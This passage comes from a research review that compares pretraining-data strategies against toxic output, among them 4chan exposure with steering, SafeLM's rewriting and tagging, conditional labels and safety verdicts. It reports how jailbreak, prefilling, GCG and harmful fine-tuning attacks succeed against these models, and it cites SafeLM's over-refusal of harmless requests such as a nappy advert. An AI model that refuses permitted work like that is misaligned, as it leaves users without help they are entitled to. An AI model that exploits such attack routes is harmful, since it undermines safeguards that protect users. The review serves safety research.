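Steering clearly made the attack less successful in both models. The difference between the steered models is less certain. The attack succeeded on 92 of 200 requests for the clean model and 77 of 200 for the 4chan model. Combining the two gives a success rate of 42.25%, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4225 × 0.5775 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.049

The 4chan model was less vulnerable by 7.5 percentage points, or about 1.5 standard errors. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large would occur about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points more vulnerable to 17 points less vulnerable. If Li and colleagues used the same 200 requests for both models, comparing the results request by request might give a clearer answer, but they published only the totals.

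The steered models also weren't equally capable. With strong steering, the clean model had a loss of 2.88 and the 4chan model had a loss of 3.23. A model that has become worse at predicting text may give fewer harmful answers just because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind. Medium steering of the 4chan model would have been a fairer comparison, but Li and colleagues tested attacks on that model only with strong steering or no steering.

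### Problems with the test data and the rater

The steering results are much better on ToxiGen than on *RealToxicityPrompts*, possibly because Li and colleagues used ToxiGen both to train the probes and as a source of test prompts. They don't mention whether they kept the two sets apart. The earlier paper *Inference-Time Intervention* separated its data in the main experiments, using half of the questions to find directions and the other half to test them. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) goes further, finding directions with online comments and testing them on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

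Reusing ToxiGen would probably make both models look less toxic than they are, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. The subject matter might explain it, because ToxiGen's hateful statements attack minorities, as many posts on the "Politically Incorrect" board do, while *RealToxicityPrompts* covers abuse from the web in general. Text from a forum full of racism may mainly help a model to isolate racism. Li and colleagues can't rule this out because they used only one source of toxic text, but the DPO results on *RealToxicityPrompts* suggest that it isn't the full explanation.

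Perspective's bias against mentions of minorities could also exaggerate the improvement on ToxiGen. One of the 4chan model's probe directions lay close to words such as "Jews". If its steering directions do too, steering may stop the model from mentioning Jewish people at all, and Perspective would then score its completions as less toxic. Li and colleagues could have checked this by counting such mentions before and after steering, or by having people rate the completions.

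### Durability

In their summary for general readers, Li and colleagues call models trained with some toxic text "safer". Apart from the attack experiment, this claim rests on toxicity scores measured immediately after treatment. They did not fine-tune the detoxified models on harmless data to see whether the toxicity came back, and their disagreement with Maini and colleagues matters most on that question.

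One concern is that detoxification can be undone. Any user of an open model could remove the steering, which returns the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 49.50, compared with 41.40 for the clean model. DPO is harder to undo, but Lee and colleagues did so in GPT-2 by adjusting seven neurons. If further training partly reverses detoxification, the 4chan model could end up more toxic than the clean model, even if it seemed less toxic at first. But its clearer representation of toxicity might instead make detoxification last longer. Nobody has tested either possibility on these models.

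### Replies and related experiments

Li and colleagues published the study in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Searches up to October 2026 found no attempt to repeat the experiment. Their claim to have given "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text therefore rests on models of one small size, trained on about 20 billion tokens of clean text and posts from one forum.

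*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a related pretraining experiment on a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences made the model significantly less biased and slightly reduced its general ability. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced general ability by about as much but did not reduce bias as much. This comparison, which Longpre and colleagues lacked, suggests that toxic sentences add little to general ability beyond what other sentences would. The results don't cover how easily the models could be detoxified afterwards.

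Ordinary models may also be easier to steer than the clean Olmo model suggests. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that a newer steering method reduced toxic output in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B from 8.42% to 0.06%, while perplexity rose from 17.9 to 21.1. The toxicity measure is different, so these figures can't be compared directly with Li and colleagues' scores. Meta's corpus probably contained a fair amount of toxic text too, but the researchers started from a finished public model and didn't need to add 4chan posts to its training data.

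*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes its findings as consistent with the idea that toxic text in pretraining leads to safer models. But its experiments concern text about how AI systems behave, so they support the idea only by analogy.

The closest thing to a reply is Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer other questions normally. If a model needs to know a subject well to learn to refuse questions about it, the filtered models should have done worse at this task.

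The result depended on the filtering method. Replacing only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder led the model to refuse health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. When whole documents were deleted, the model learned to distinguish health questions from others poorly and refused both almost equally often.

Rathi and Radford argue that the first result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect unfamiliar text. A toxic remark usually consists of familiar words, so detecting it depends on their combined meaning. Rathi and Radford tested this explanation with linear probes. Filtered models separated medical from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, where both kinds of text were unfamiliar.

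If this explanation is right, filtering should cause the most trouble with veiled insults made of ordinary words. A slur that the model has hardly ever seen would be more like an unfamiliar medical term, and it would be easier to teach the model to avoid it. Li and colleagues could look for this difference in their existing models by scoring completions that contain slurs separately from those that don't.

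## Safe-only data against harmful text rewritten with explanation

A developer who finds an abusive page in a corpus can have another language model rewrite it to cover the same subject and explain what was wrong with the original. Maini and colleagues built SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, largely on this idea. After further training on harmless mathematics, SafeLM gave far fewer harmful answers than a model pretrained on the original pages, and a model pretrained on only the safest pages gave the most. The evidence for rewriting is fairly good. The safe-only model's result is weak evidence against safe-only data, though it appears to support Li and colleagues' view that models need some toxic text.

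### Scoring and rewriting web pages

SafeLM's corpus consists mainly of educational web pages, along with programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Maini and colleagues first scored the web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They scored each page by its most unsafe content, and the score determined how they handled the page.

| Score | Examples from the scoring rules | Treatment |
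|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Keep |
| 1 | "Damn", passing references to alcohol | Rewrite |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual medical advice, brief mentions of politics or religion | Rewrite |
| 3 | Insults to social groups, stereotypes, moderate violence | Rewrite |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to crime | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for crime | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

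GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample of pages by these rules. For the whole corpus, the researchers used two cheaper classifiers and took the higher of the two scores, to miss as few unsafe pages as possible. As a result, the pair often marks harmless pages as unsafe. The researchers rejected an even less reliable classifier, which gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens a 3 for "illegal activity".

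Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the text. It was instructed to use formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child, all suitable for pupils of about 12. It also had to make every sentence safe even out of context and explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive. This produced about 100 billion tokens.

Rewriting can change the facts as well as the tone, as one example shows. The original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynching was a painful part of American history and had to do with racism. The printed part of the conversation leaves out the place and the year, and it describes the victims hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention.

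Maini and colleagues turned the worst pages, those scoring 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and another politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations to make the dialogues more diverse. They then used Llama to turn the dialogues into articles like those on educational websites, and they call these articles moral education.

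### The harmfulness tag

The last measure is a special token, or tag, that marks text as potentially unsafe. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions, only in unsafe passages. The number of tags was 5% of a passage's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. Because the model is trained to predict the next token, it learns to give the tag a higher probability when the surrounding text is harmful.

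The model can then avoid harmful text with a decoding method called SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search keeps several drafts of an answer, extends each one with a few possible next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Before that last step, SafeBeam computes how likely the tag is to come next in each extended draft and discards the half where it is most likely.

In an invented example, four drafts have log-probabilities of −4.1, −4.5, −4.9 and −5.6, and the tag's probabilities after them are 0.30, 0.02, 0.22 and 0.01. Ordinary beam search with room for two drafts would keep the first and second. SafeBeam discards the first and third because the tag is more likely after them, so it keeps the second and fourth. Because SafeBeam only compares drafts with each other, it discards half of them even when all are harmless and keeps half even when all are harmful.

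In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that ran the 4chan experiments, object to placing the tags at random. A tag can come before the harmful words it is supposed to mark, so the model doesn't learn to judge what it has just written. They argue that this is why the tags do little without SafeBeam.

### Safety before and after training on mathematics

After pretraining, all the models received the same kind of post-training on ordinary conversations and examples of refusing harmful requests. The models that had learned the tag also received a few tagged examples. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models with one pass through GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and measured how often they gave harmful answers to requests from four standard test sets. From the third row on, each row of the table adds something to the row above.

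| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| All pages, as found | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

Rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with safe pages alone. Adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and adding moral education by another 5.1. The paper describes moral education as bringing the largest gain, but by these figures its gain was the smallest. Moral education was added last and was made from the refusal dialogues, so it may have repeated some of what the model had already learned from them. It might have lowered the rate more if it had been added first.

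The refusal dialogues closely resemble the examples developers use in ordinary safety training. Their effect is good evidence for starting safety training earlier, but it is little help in judging whether a model benefits from reading toxic text.

The last row is the only one that changes how the model generates text as well as what it was trained on. The NeurIPS version of the paper by Maini and colleagues reports an overall improvement from 38.8% to 8.4%, and a chart in the paper shows how much of that depends on SafeBeam.

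| Model | Base model | After safety training | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The researchers tested the base models by rewording harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for the models to complete. They report harmful completion rates of 44% with standard pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining, but the 11% was measured with the SafeBeam decoding method. With ordinary decoding, safety pretraining reduced the rate by only about a third.

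SafeBeam also accounts for nearly half of the difference after training on mathematics. The middle row probably describes a model trained with tags. If so, the tags alone did not lower the rate, since the model without them had a rate of 20.0%. SafeBeam can't be used on the standard model, which never learned the tag. But a developer could screen that model's answers with a separate classifier, as Welbl and colleagues did with good results. Maini and colleagues did not include this comparison.

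Right after safety training, all three models look almost perfect, with scores at most 1.6 points apart. The safety examples covered requests much like those in the tests, so even the standard model had learned to refuse them. A developer who tested only at that stage might reasonably conclude that pretraining data hardly matters.

Training on mathematics then brought each model most of the way back to its starting level. The standard model started at 44.1% and ended at 38.8%, while SafeLM, the safety-pretrained model, started at 28.8% and ended at 23.0%. The tests before and after were of different kinds, so the close match may be partly a coincidence. It still suggests that SafeLM's safety training was not much more durable than the standard model's, and that SafeLM mainly had less harmful behaviour to return to. The paper calls SafeLM's increase after mathematics training "marginal", which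 is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.7% to 23.0%.

If toxicity returns in the same way, that would be an argument against pretraining on 4chan posts, since models pretrained on them start out more toxic than a model pretrained on clean data.

SafeLM also held up poorly against deliberate attack. After Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, its attack success rate on a different set of requests rose above 75%, about as high as their own standard model's. With SafeBeam, the rate still exceeded 60%.

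The percentages also vary a lot between laboratories. Li, Tang and colleagues gave the same completion test to a standard base model of SafeLM's size, pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. It produced harmful completions 9.89% of the time, compared with 44.1% for Maini and colleagues' standard model and 11.6% for SafeLM with SafeBeam. Li, Tang and colleagues used a sixth as many tokens as Maini and colleagues and may have judged the answers differently. Rates from the two studies can't be compared.

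### Tagging in pretraining or only in fine-tuning

Tagging a whole pretraining corpus takes much more work than introducing the tag only in post-training. Maini and colleagues tried the post-training method and got an attack success rate of about 30% after further training on mathematics, compared with about 8% for the model that had learned the tag in pretraining. They conclude that fine-tuning can't remove unsafe behaviour that a model acquired earlier, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place.

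But the two models differed in more than the tagging. The one with the 30% rate had standard pretraining, while the one with the 8% rate seems to have also been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. It is fairer to compare each model with the most similar one that had no tags. Tagging in post-training reduced the rate from 38.8% to 30%, or by nearly a quarter, while tagging in pretraining reduced it from 20.0% to 8%, or by 60%. Early tagging still had the larger effect, though the gap is smaller than the fourfold difference suggests.

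### Why the safe-only model did worse

Maini and colleagues write that the safe-only model did not learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. Li and colleagues argue something similar about toxicity, and the explanation may be right. However, the relevant comparison is between 38.8% for the original pages and 43.8% for the safe ones, a 5-point gap between what appear to be single training runs, with no margin of error given. Fine-tuning can shift a small model's behaviour quite a bit from one run to the next, so a repeat might shrink the gap or reverse it.

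The safe-only corpus also has a different mix of subjects. A page loses its score of 0 if it briefly mentions politics or religion or gives casual medical advice, and the classifiers also reject many harmless pages. The safe-only model was therefore trained on less text about many of the subjects that harmful requests involve, such as medicine, money and law. The lack of ordinary text on these subjects, rather than the lack of abusive text, might explain its failure.

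The corpus was also smaller, but that doesn't seem to have hurt the model's general performance. It averaged 42.7% on nine standard tests, against 42.8% for the model trained on all pages. This weakens the paper's warning that safe-only training risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, although a later experiment by the same group partly supports it. In that experiment, Sam and colleagues found that a safe-only model answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, while a model pretrained with the rewritten pages and refusals from the beginning answered 12.7%.

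Researchers could separate these explanations by training two more models, which Maini and colleagues did not do. One would use a random selection of pages as large as the safe-only corpus, and the other would use safe pages chosen to match the original mix of subjects. If both did better than the safe-only model, the missing harmful text would be a likely cause.

The safe-only model had already seen unsafe patterns when it was tested, because its post-training included harmful requests. Rathi and Radford's experiment with hidden medical words also suggests that a model can be trained to refuse questions on a subject it has learned little about.

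In the later experiment, by Sam and colleagues, the safe-only base model was again the least safe with ordinary decoding. This doesn't replicate the earlier result, because they compared that model only with models trained on rewritten pages and refusals. Without a model trained on the original pages, the experiment can't show whether raw harmful text is better than none.

### Explained exposure and raw exposure

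The case for rewriting is stronger. Adding rewritten pages to the safe ones lowered the attack success rate by twice the difference between the safe-only and original corpora, and the resulting model also did better than the one trained on the original pages. Before tags were introduced, the models with the lowest rates were trained on text that mainly explained harmful subjects, and the tagged model was trained on harmful passages with a warning attached. The results therefore support teaching a model about harm over showing it raw abuse, and they give little support to adding unlabelled 4chan posts.

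It is less clear which part of the rewriting helps. The new pages restore subjects that the safe-only corpus lacks, and they explain why certain ideas are harmful. They also come from a model that Meta had already trained to be safe, so SafeLM may simply have picked up that model's cautious manner. Training on harmful pages rewritten in neutral language, without the explanations, would show whether the explanations matter. Training on harmless pages rewritten in the same classroom style would show how much of the benefit comes from the manner alone.

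Li, Tang and colleagues got the opposite result in a test with invented drugs. They trained small models of 135 million parameters on statements about which drugs cause which outcomes. Saying that drug B causes heart failure counted as safe, since a patient might need to know about side effects. Naming a drug in answer to someone who wants to cause heart failure counted as harmful. They left the harmful statements out of one model's training data, and for another model they rewrote those statements to describe the outcome as dangerous. They then either attacked both models by writing the first word of the answer or fine-tuned them on harmless questions.

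| Training data | Harmful answers when the attacker starts the reply | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |

The first model could still give harmful answers because it had learned that drug B causes heart failure and could reverse the statement. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

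Rewriting probably did worse here because adding a warning to a dangerous fact doesn't hide the fact. A sentence that calls it dangerous to cause heart failure with drug B still reveals which drug to use, but an explanation of why an insult is hurtful needn't repeat the insult. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that rewriting works for dangerous knowledge, but is weaker evidence about toxic language. Maini and colleagues' tests don't fill that gap, because they count answers to harmful requests of all kinds, including fraud and malware, and don't measure how often SafeLM insults anyone.

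### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

Maini and colleagues tested whether training on billions of tokens of warnings makes a model refuse harmless requests. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, safety pretraining made the models no more likely to refuse and possibly slightly more helpful. In their introduction, however, they concede "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

Li, Tang and colleagues report "severe overrefusal" in the finished SafeLM. It refused to write a comma-free itinerary for a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate for Japan. It also refused to write an advertisement for nappies because it would not promote children's products.

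| Test | Standard model | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful responses to 300 ordinary requests | 93.67% | 88.66% |
| Precise instructions followed (IFEval, strict scoring) | 27.36% | 13.12% |
| Answers preferred to those of an older OpenAI model | 23.33% | 38% |

The difference in the first row is 15 requests out of 300, or a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but not large. The drop on IFEval, which tests instructions such as avoiding commas, is much bigger. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute it to refusals as well. But a model that gives helpful responses to 89% of ordinary requests would have to refuse far more often on IFEval for refusals to halve its score. SafeLM's answers also won more comparisons than the standard model's, which might not have happened if refusals were common.

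The two models had different post-training, and SafeLM had six times as much pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues trained their standard model on a newer collection of instructions, which may have taught it to follow formatting rules better. Their results are a reason for caution about using SafeLM, but they can't show that its pretraining data caused the refusals.

Maini and colleagues' comparison is better suited to that question because their models shared nearly all of their post-training. The later experiment by Sam and colleagues points to the same conclusion. With ordinary decoding, models trained on the rewritten pages and refusals from an earlier stage answered harmless requests slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their remaining answers was helpful. So the pretraining data may not be causing the refusals, while SafeBeam and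 post-training cause some of them. All five researchers on the later paper also worked on SafeLM, so independent confirmation would help.

### When to introduce the rewritten text

Sam and colleagues tested whether a model should read safe pages first and meet harmful subjects later. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each, adding the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. They also ran a version with the harmfulness tag.

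With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% was usually safest, and after fine-tuning on mathematics, 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the tag means.

The pattern was different for GCG attacks, which add an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. With SafeBeam again, the models that started after 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the one that started at the beginning. With ordinary decoding, the timing made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted them. A developer would therefore have to decide which threat matters most before choosing a schedule.

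Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need to understand ordinary language before it can learn from safety lessons, and that lessons given too early may teach only shallow rules. If they are right, early training doesn't need to include harmful subjects, since the best model after training on mathematics had only safe pages in its first 120 billion tokens.

However, the experiment changed the amount of safety text along with the timing. A model that started on safety text after 60% of training had only 240 billion tokens left, while the one that started at the beginning had all 600 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety text did not consistently make the models safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. But an intermediate amount could work best, much as Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts. Giving every model the same amount of rewritten text at different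 points in training would show whether the timing matters.

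## Keeping harmful text but labelling it

Instead of rewriting a harmful page, a developer can keep it unchanged and label it as harmful, in the hope that the model will learn from the text without imitating it. Models trained and used with such labels write less toxic text, or give fewer harmful answers, than models trained on the same text without them. However, the difference between labelling and filtering is smaller than it appears from the published figures, and labels give a model information that toxic text alone does not.

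### Marking each sentence as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. The model then trained on labels and sentences together, with the usual loss:

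−log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Here x₁ is the first sentence, c₁ is its label, and π is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. Each label comes before its sentence, so the model learns which sentences tend to follow "good" and which follow "bad". The researchers call this conditional training. To get clean text, they start the model with "good" and prevent it from writing either label.

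In the earlier invented example, 3 of every 100 continuations of an opening are insults. If the classifier catches 90% of them and never flags harmless text, it labels 2.7 continuations "bad" and 97.3 "good", and 0.3 of the "good" ones are insults it missed. After the "good" label, the model minimizes its loss by giving insults a probability of 0.3/97.3, or about 0.3%. Deleting the 2.7 flagged insults would lead to the same probability. In theory, then, labelling makes a model's output no cleaner than filtering with the same classifier, but it lets the model learn from the flagged text.

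In the experiment, labelling the text, known as conditional training, gave the best combination of low toxicity and general ability, though filtering was a strong competitor. When the models wrote without a prompt, their text had an average toxicity probability, as measured by Detoxify, of 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The filter dropped whole documents based on their average score and repeated the remaining ones to fill the same training budget, while the labels applied to single sentences. This difference in how the methods sorted text may explain why labelling did somewhat better than filtering.

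The filtered model also lost little general ability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests run after fine-tuning, it averaged 71.0, compared with 71.4 for the labelled model and 72.1 for the standard one. Repeated fine-tuning runs varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points, so the labelled and filtered models practically tied.

Korbak and colleagues then had an OpenAI model search for prompts that would provoke toxic text, over ten rounds. Completions of the most effective prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.96 for the standard model, but only 0.16 for the labelled model. The model trained on filtered data also resisted the search well. However, the scores were still rising in the tenth round, so a longer search would probably have found more effective prompts. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence, produced the most robust model, but its robustness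 is less impressive because it was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage.

Detoxify both labelled the training text and graded the output, as Perspective does in many studies. The listed threshold for "good" text is very strict at 0.00056, apparently a toxicity probability, so many of the "bad" sentences must have been ones no reader would find offensive. The model may have learned to avoid anything slightly suspicious, which could include harmless mentions of minorities if Detoxify has some of Perspective's faults.

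Korbak and colleagues also tested adding labels partway through pretraining, after 50% or 90% of it had been completed without them. Neither model became as clean as the one trained with labels throughout. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' view that unsafe patterns are hard to remove later, but these models also saw far fewer labels, only a tenth as many for the one that started at 90%. Labelling only part of the data may still be enough. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google got good results for toxicity in its PaLM 2 model by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

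### Toxicity labels in plain language

Prabhumoye and colleagues used human-readable labels. They worked with 2,000-token samples, each with a Perspective toxicity score. Their first method, MEDA, put "toxicity: 0.5" before most samples scoring at least 0.5, and "toxicity: 0.1" before half of those scoring under 0.1. Their second, INST, used sentences such as "This is a toxic post". It labelled 3.7% of the corpus as toxic and 31% as non-toxic, and left the rest unchanged.

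For comparison, they replaced every sample scoring 0.5 or more with a non-toxic one. Unlike the filters Longpre and colleagues used, this kept the amount of text constant. The table gives each model's toxicity probability on *RealToxicityPrompts*. The last column gives the average detection score on four tests of offensive language, where guessing would score 50.

| Model | Toxicity, 1.3 billion parameters | Toxicity, 8.3 billion parameters | Detection, 8.3 billion parameters |
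|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.37 | 0.35 | 54.7 |
| Toxic samples replaced | 0.31 | 0.28 | 61.0 |
| INST, ordinary prompts | 0.34 | 0.30 | 61.7 |
| INST, non-toxic label before each prompt | 0.14 | 0.11 | not tested |

INST did much better than filtering when the prompt began with a non-toxic label, and slightly worse when it didn't. MEDA behaved similarly, scoring 0.16 with the label and 0.34 without it in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Whoever runs the model must therefore add the label to every prompt to get the benefit. Prabhumoye and colleagues also acknowledge that a user can deliberately get toxic text by adding the toxic label instead. That matters little for a company that controls every prompt, but anyone who downloads an open model can do it.

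The comparison also favours INST because its non-toxic label marks samples scoring below 0.1, while the filter removed only those scoring 0.5 or more. The closest equivalent would be a filter that kept only samples below 0.1. The researchers tried somewhat stricter filters on a model with 357 million parameters. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.35 increased the reduction in toxicity probability from 18.5% to 30.8% and then 36.8%. INST with its label achieved 59.3% on that model. A filter at 0.1 might have matched INST, but it would have discarded nearly two thirds of the corpus, and the researchers avoided lower thresholds because they would have struggled to find enough clean text to replace what was removed. Labelling lets a developer single out the cleanest third of the corpus without discarding the rest.

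The detection scores bear on a question that Longpre and colleagues left open, whether models recognise toxicity less well because toxic text is missing or because there is less text overall. In the 8.3-billion-parameter models, replacing the toxic samples raised detection by 6.3 points, almost as much as INST did. In a separate test on a small model, deleting 2.5% of documents without replacing them lowered detection by 8%. These results are only weak evidence that the loss of text overall is responsible. The four smaller standard models scored between 50.0 and 53.8, barely better than guessing, and a change of a few points in such a model means very little. Even the largest models recognised offensive language poorly when given only 32 examples.

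### Verdicts after each passage

In safety reflection pretraining, Li, Tang and colleagues put the label after the text. They split each document into passages of at most 100 words, without breaking sentences, and had a small safety classifier judge the passages. They inserted a short verdict after each one, either "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict they added the token that marks the end of a text, so that the model would learn to stop there.

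Putting the label before the text, as in conditional training, teaches the model to write text that fits a given label, while putting it after the text teaches the model to judge what it has just read or written. SafeLM's tag, which is placed at random, doesn't reliably teach either skill.

The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They used the same kind of verdicts in supervised fine-tuning as in pretraining, with the first verdict judging the user's request and later ones judging the model's answer. For comparison, they trained models with verdicts in only one of the two stages, or in neither. Post-training included safety examples for all the models.

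They attacked the models in two ways. One was a *prefilling* attack, in which the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The other was GCG, which they ran on two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied with the request, as judged by another language model.

| Verdicts used in | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
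|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the verdicts in post-training, which lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks by 46.6 points. Adding verdicts to pretraining as well lowered it by another 10.2 points, more than halving what remained, and cut the success rate of GCG on AdvBench by nearly four fifths. Verdicts in pretraining alone gave no protection, presumably because ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to answer without them. A developer who can't afford to judge a whole corpus could therefore get much of the benefit from post-training alone.

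Pretraining with verdicts also made the model better at recognising unsafe answers. It caught 91.2% of them when verdicts were used in both pretraining and post-training, compared with 80.4% when they were used only in post-training. Precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, fell slightly from 97.8% to 94.9%. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider range of subjects in the pretraining corpus. The advantage persisted when they repeated the comparison on models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. It shrank as the models grew, because larger models learned to recognise unsafe text quickly from post-training alone. The advantage could be negligible at the size of today's leading models.

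Before any fine-tuning, verdicts lowered the base models' rate of harmful completions from 9.89% to 2.92% on the completion test from the SafeLM experiments. The rate fell to 1.01% in a variant where a much larger language model also wrote a hint of about 15 words after each verdict, summarising the next passage. Some of this reduction probably comes from the end-of-text token after unsafe verdicts. A model that stops after its first harmful sentence may be just as inclined to write it.

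That limits how much the method could do for toxic language. In one of the paper's examples, a prefilled answer about breaking into a car continues with a muddled sentence about tools before the model labels it unsafe and stops. Incomplete instructions may be useless, but an insult can be a single word, and the user will have read it before the label appears. A developer could hold back each passage until the model has labelled it, which would add a short delay. The experiments don't measure toxic generation, so how well this would work is a guess.

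The verdicts don't seem to make the model refuse too much. It gave helpful responses to 96% of 300 ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for the model without verdicts. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge.

### Fine-tuning the labelled model

Li, Tang and colleagues assume that a company runs the model and lets customers fine-tune it through a service. The company can then mix about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data and begin every answer with the marker that opens a verdict, so the model has to give one. With both precautions, the attack success rate was zero after fine-tuning on school mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

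Without them, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%. The variant with hints was no more durable, and its rate reached 33.5% after training on mathematics. So the model stops judging its text if the new training data contains no verdicts, even though it was trained to do so throughout pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that their method fails for open models.

### An artificial medical world

When a model is trained on real web pages, it is hard to know whether it learned a harmful ability from a harmful page or worked it out from harmless ones. To separate the two, Li, Tang and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 outcomes. Their small models learned about medicine only from sentences the researchers made from templates.

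Statements that name a dangerous outcome first and then a drug that causes it count as harmful, while the same facts stated drug first, such as "drug B causes heart failure", count as safe warnings. When the outcome is good, such as lower blood pressure, statements in either order count as harmless.

When only the harmful direction was removed, the model refused direct requests, but attacks still succeeded 30.6% of the time with prefilling and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Its training data still included many sentences that go from a good outcome back to the drug that causes it, so the model could learn to reverse such facts, and it reversed the dangerous ones too.

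Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome prevented nearly all of this but cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. The researchers describe this as a severe loss of ability, but part of the drop comes from questions about which dangerous outcome a drug causes, because this model had never read the answers. If those questions were a third of the test, as the paper's description suggests, and the model got all of them wrong while doing as well as before on the others, accuracy would be about 49%, slightly below the actual score. The filter therefore seems to have deprived the model of the facts it removed but done little other damage. Those facts are still useful, since patients ask about side effects.

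The model with verdicts did best overall. It gave in 7.6% of the time to the harder of two prefilling attacks, in which the attacker began the answer with a false verdict of "safe". Its rate after harmless fine-tuning was 2.2%, and its accuracy was 75.0%. A model that had verdicts only in post-training gave in to the same prefilling attack 44.2% of the time, so verdicts in pretraining mattered more here than on web pages.

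This is good evidence that a filter can remove every harmful statement and leave the harmful ability intact, provided the remaining text implies what the filter removed. Something similar could happen with toxic language. A model can learn which group a slur insults from a page on the word's history, and if it can also get from the group back to the word, it can supply the slur when someone asks for it. A toxicity filter may well keep that page because its tone is calm and scholarly. But most toxicity tests measure whether a model insults people unprompted, not whether it supplies a slur on request, and for unprompted insults the tone of the training text probably matters more than the facts in it.

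### Exposure and labelled exposure

These results don't necessarily support Li and colleagues' advice to include 4chan posts in pretraining, even though the labelled models also benefit from text that a filter would remove. The 4chan posts had no labels, so a model trained on them has to learn which ones are abusive from the text alone, while a labelled model is given a classifier's label with each sentence or passage. The classifier was trained on other labelled examples, so the labelled model is partly learning from those too. Any improvement in recognising or avoiding harm may come entirely from those examples rather than from the toxic text.

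MedSafetyWorld trained its model with verdicts on the filtered data, so that model never read the harmful statements in pretraining. Its advantage over the filtered model without verdicts must therefore come from the verdicts, in pretraining and post-training together. The researchers also trained a model with the harmful statements and no verdicts, but they didn't train one with both. Doing so would have shown whether harmful text adds anything when the verdicts are present.

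In their web experiment, by contrast, all the models trained on the same pages, so the differences between them are due to the verdicts. But no model trained on those pages with the unsafe passages removed. The pages were also educational and had already been filtered for quality and safety, so they probably contained little abuse.

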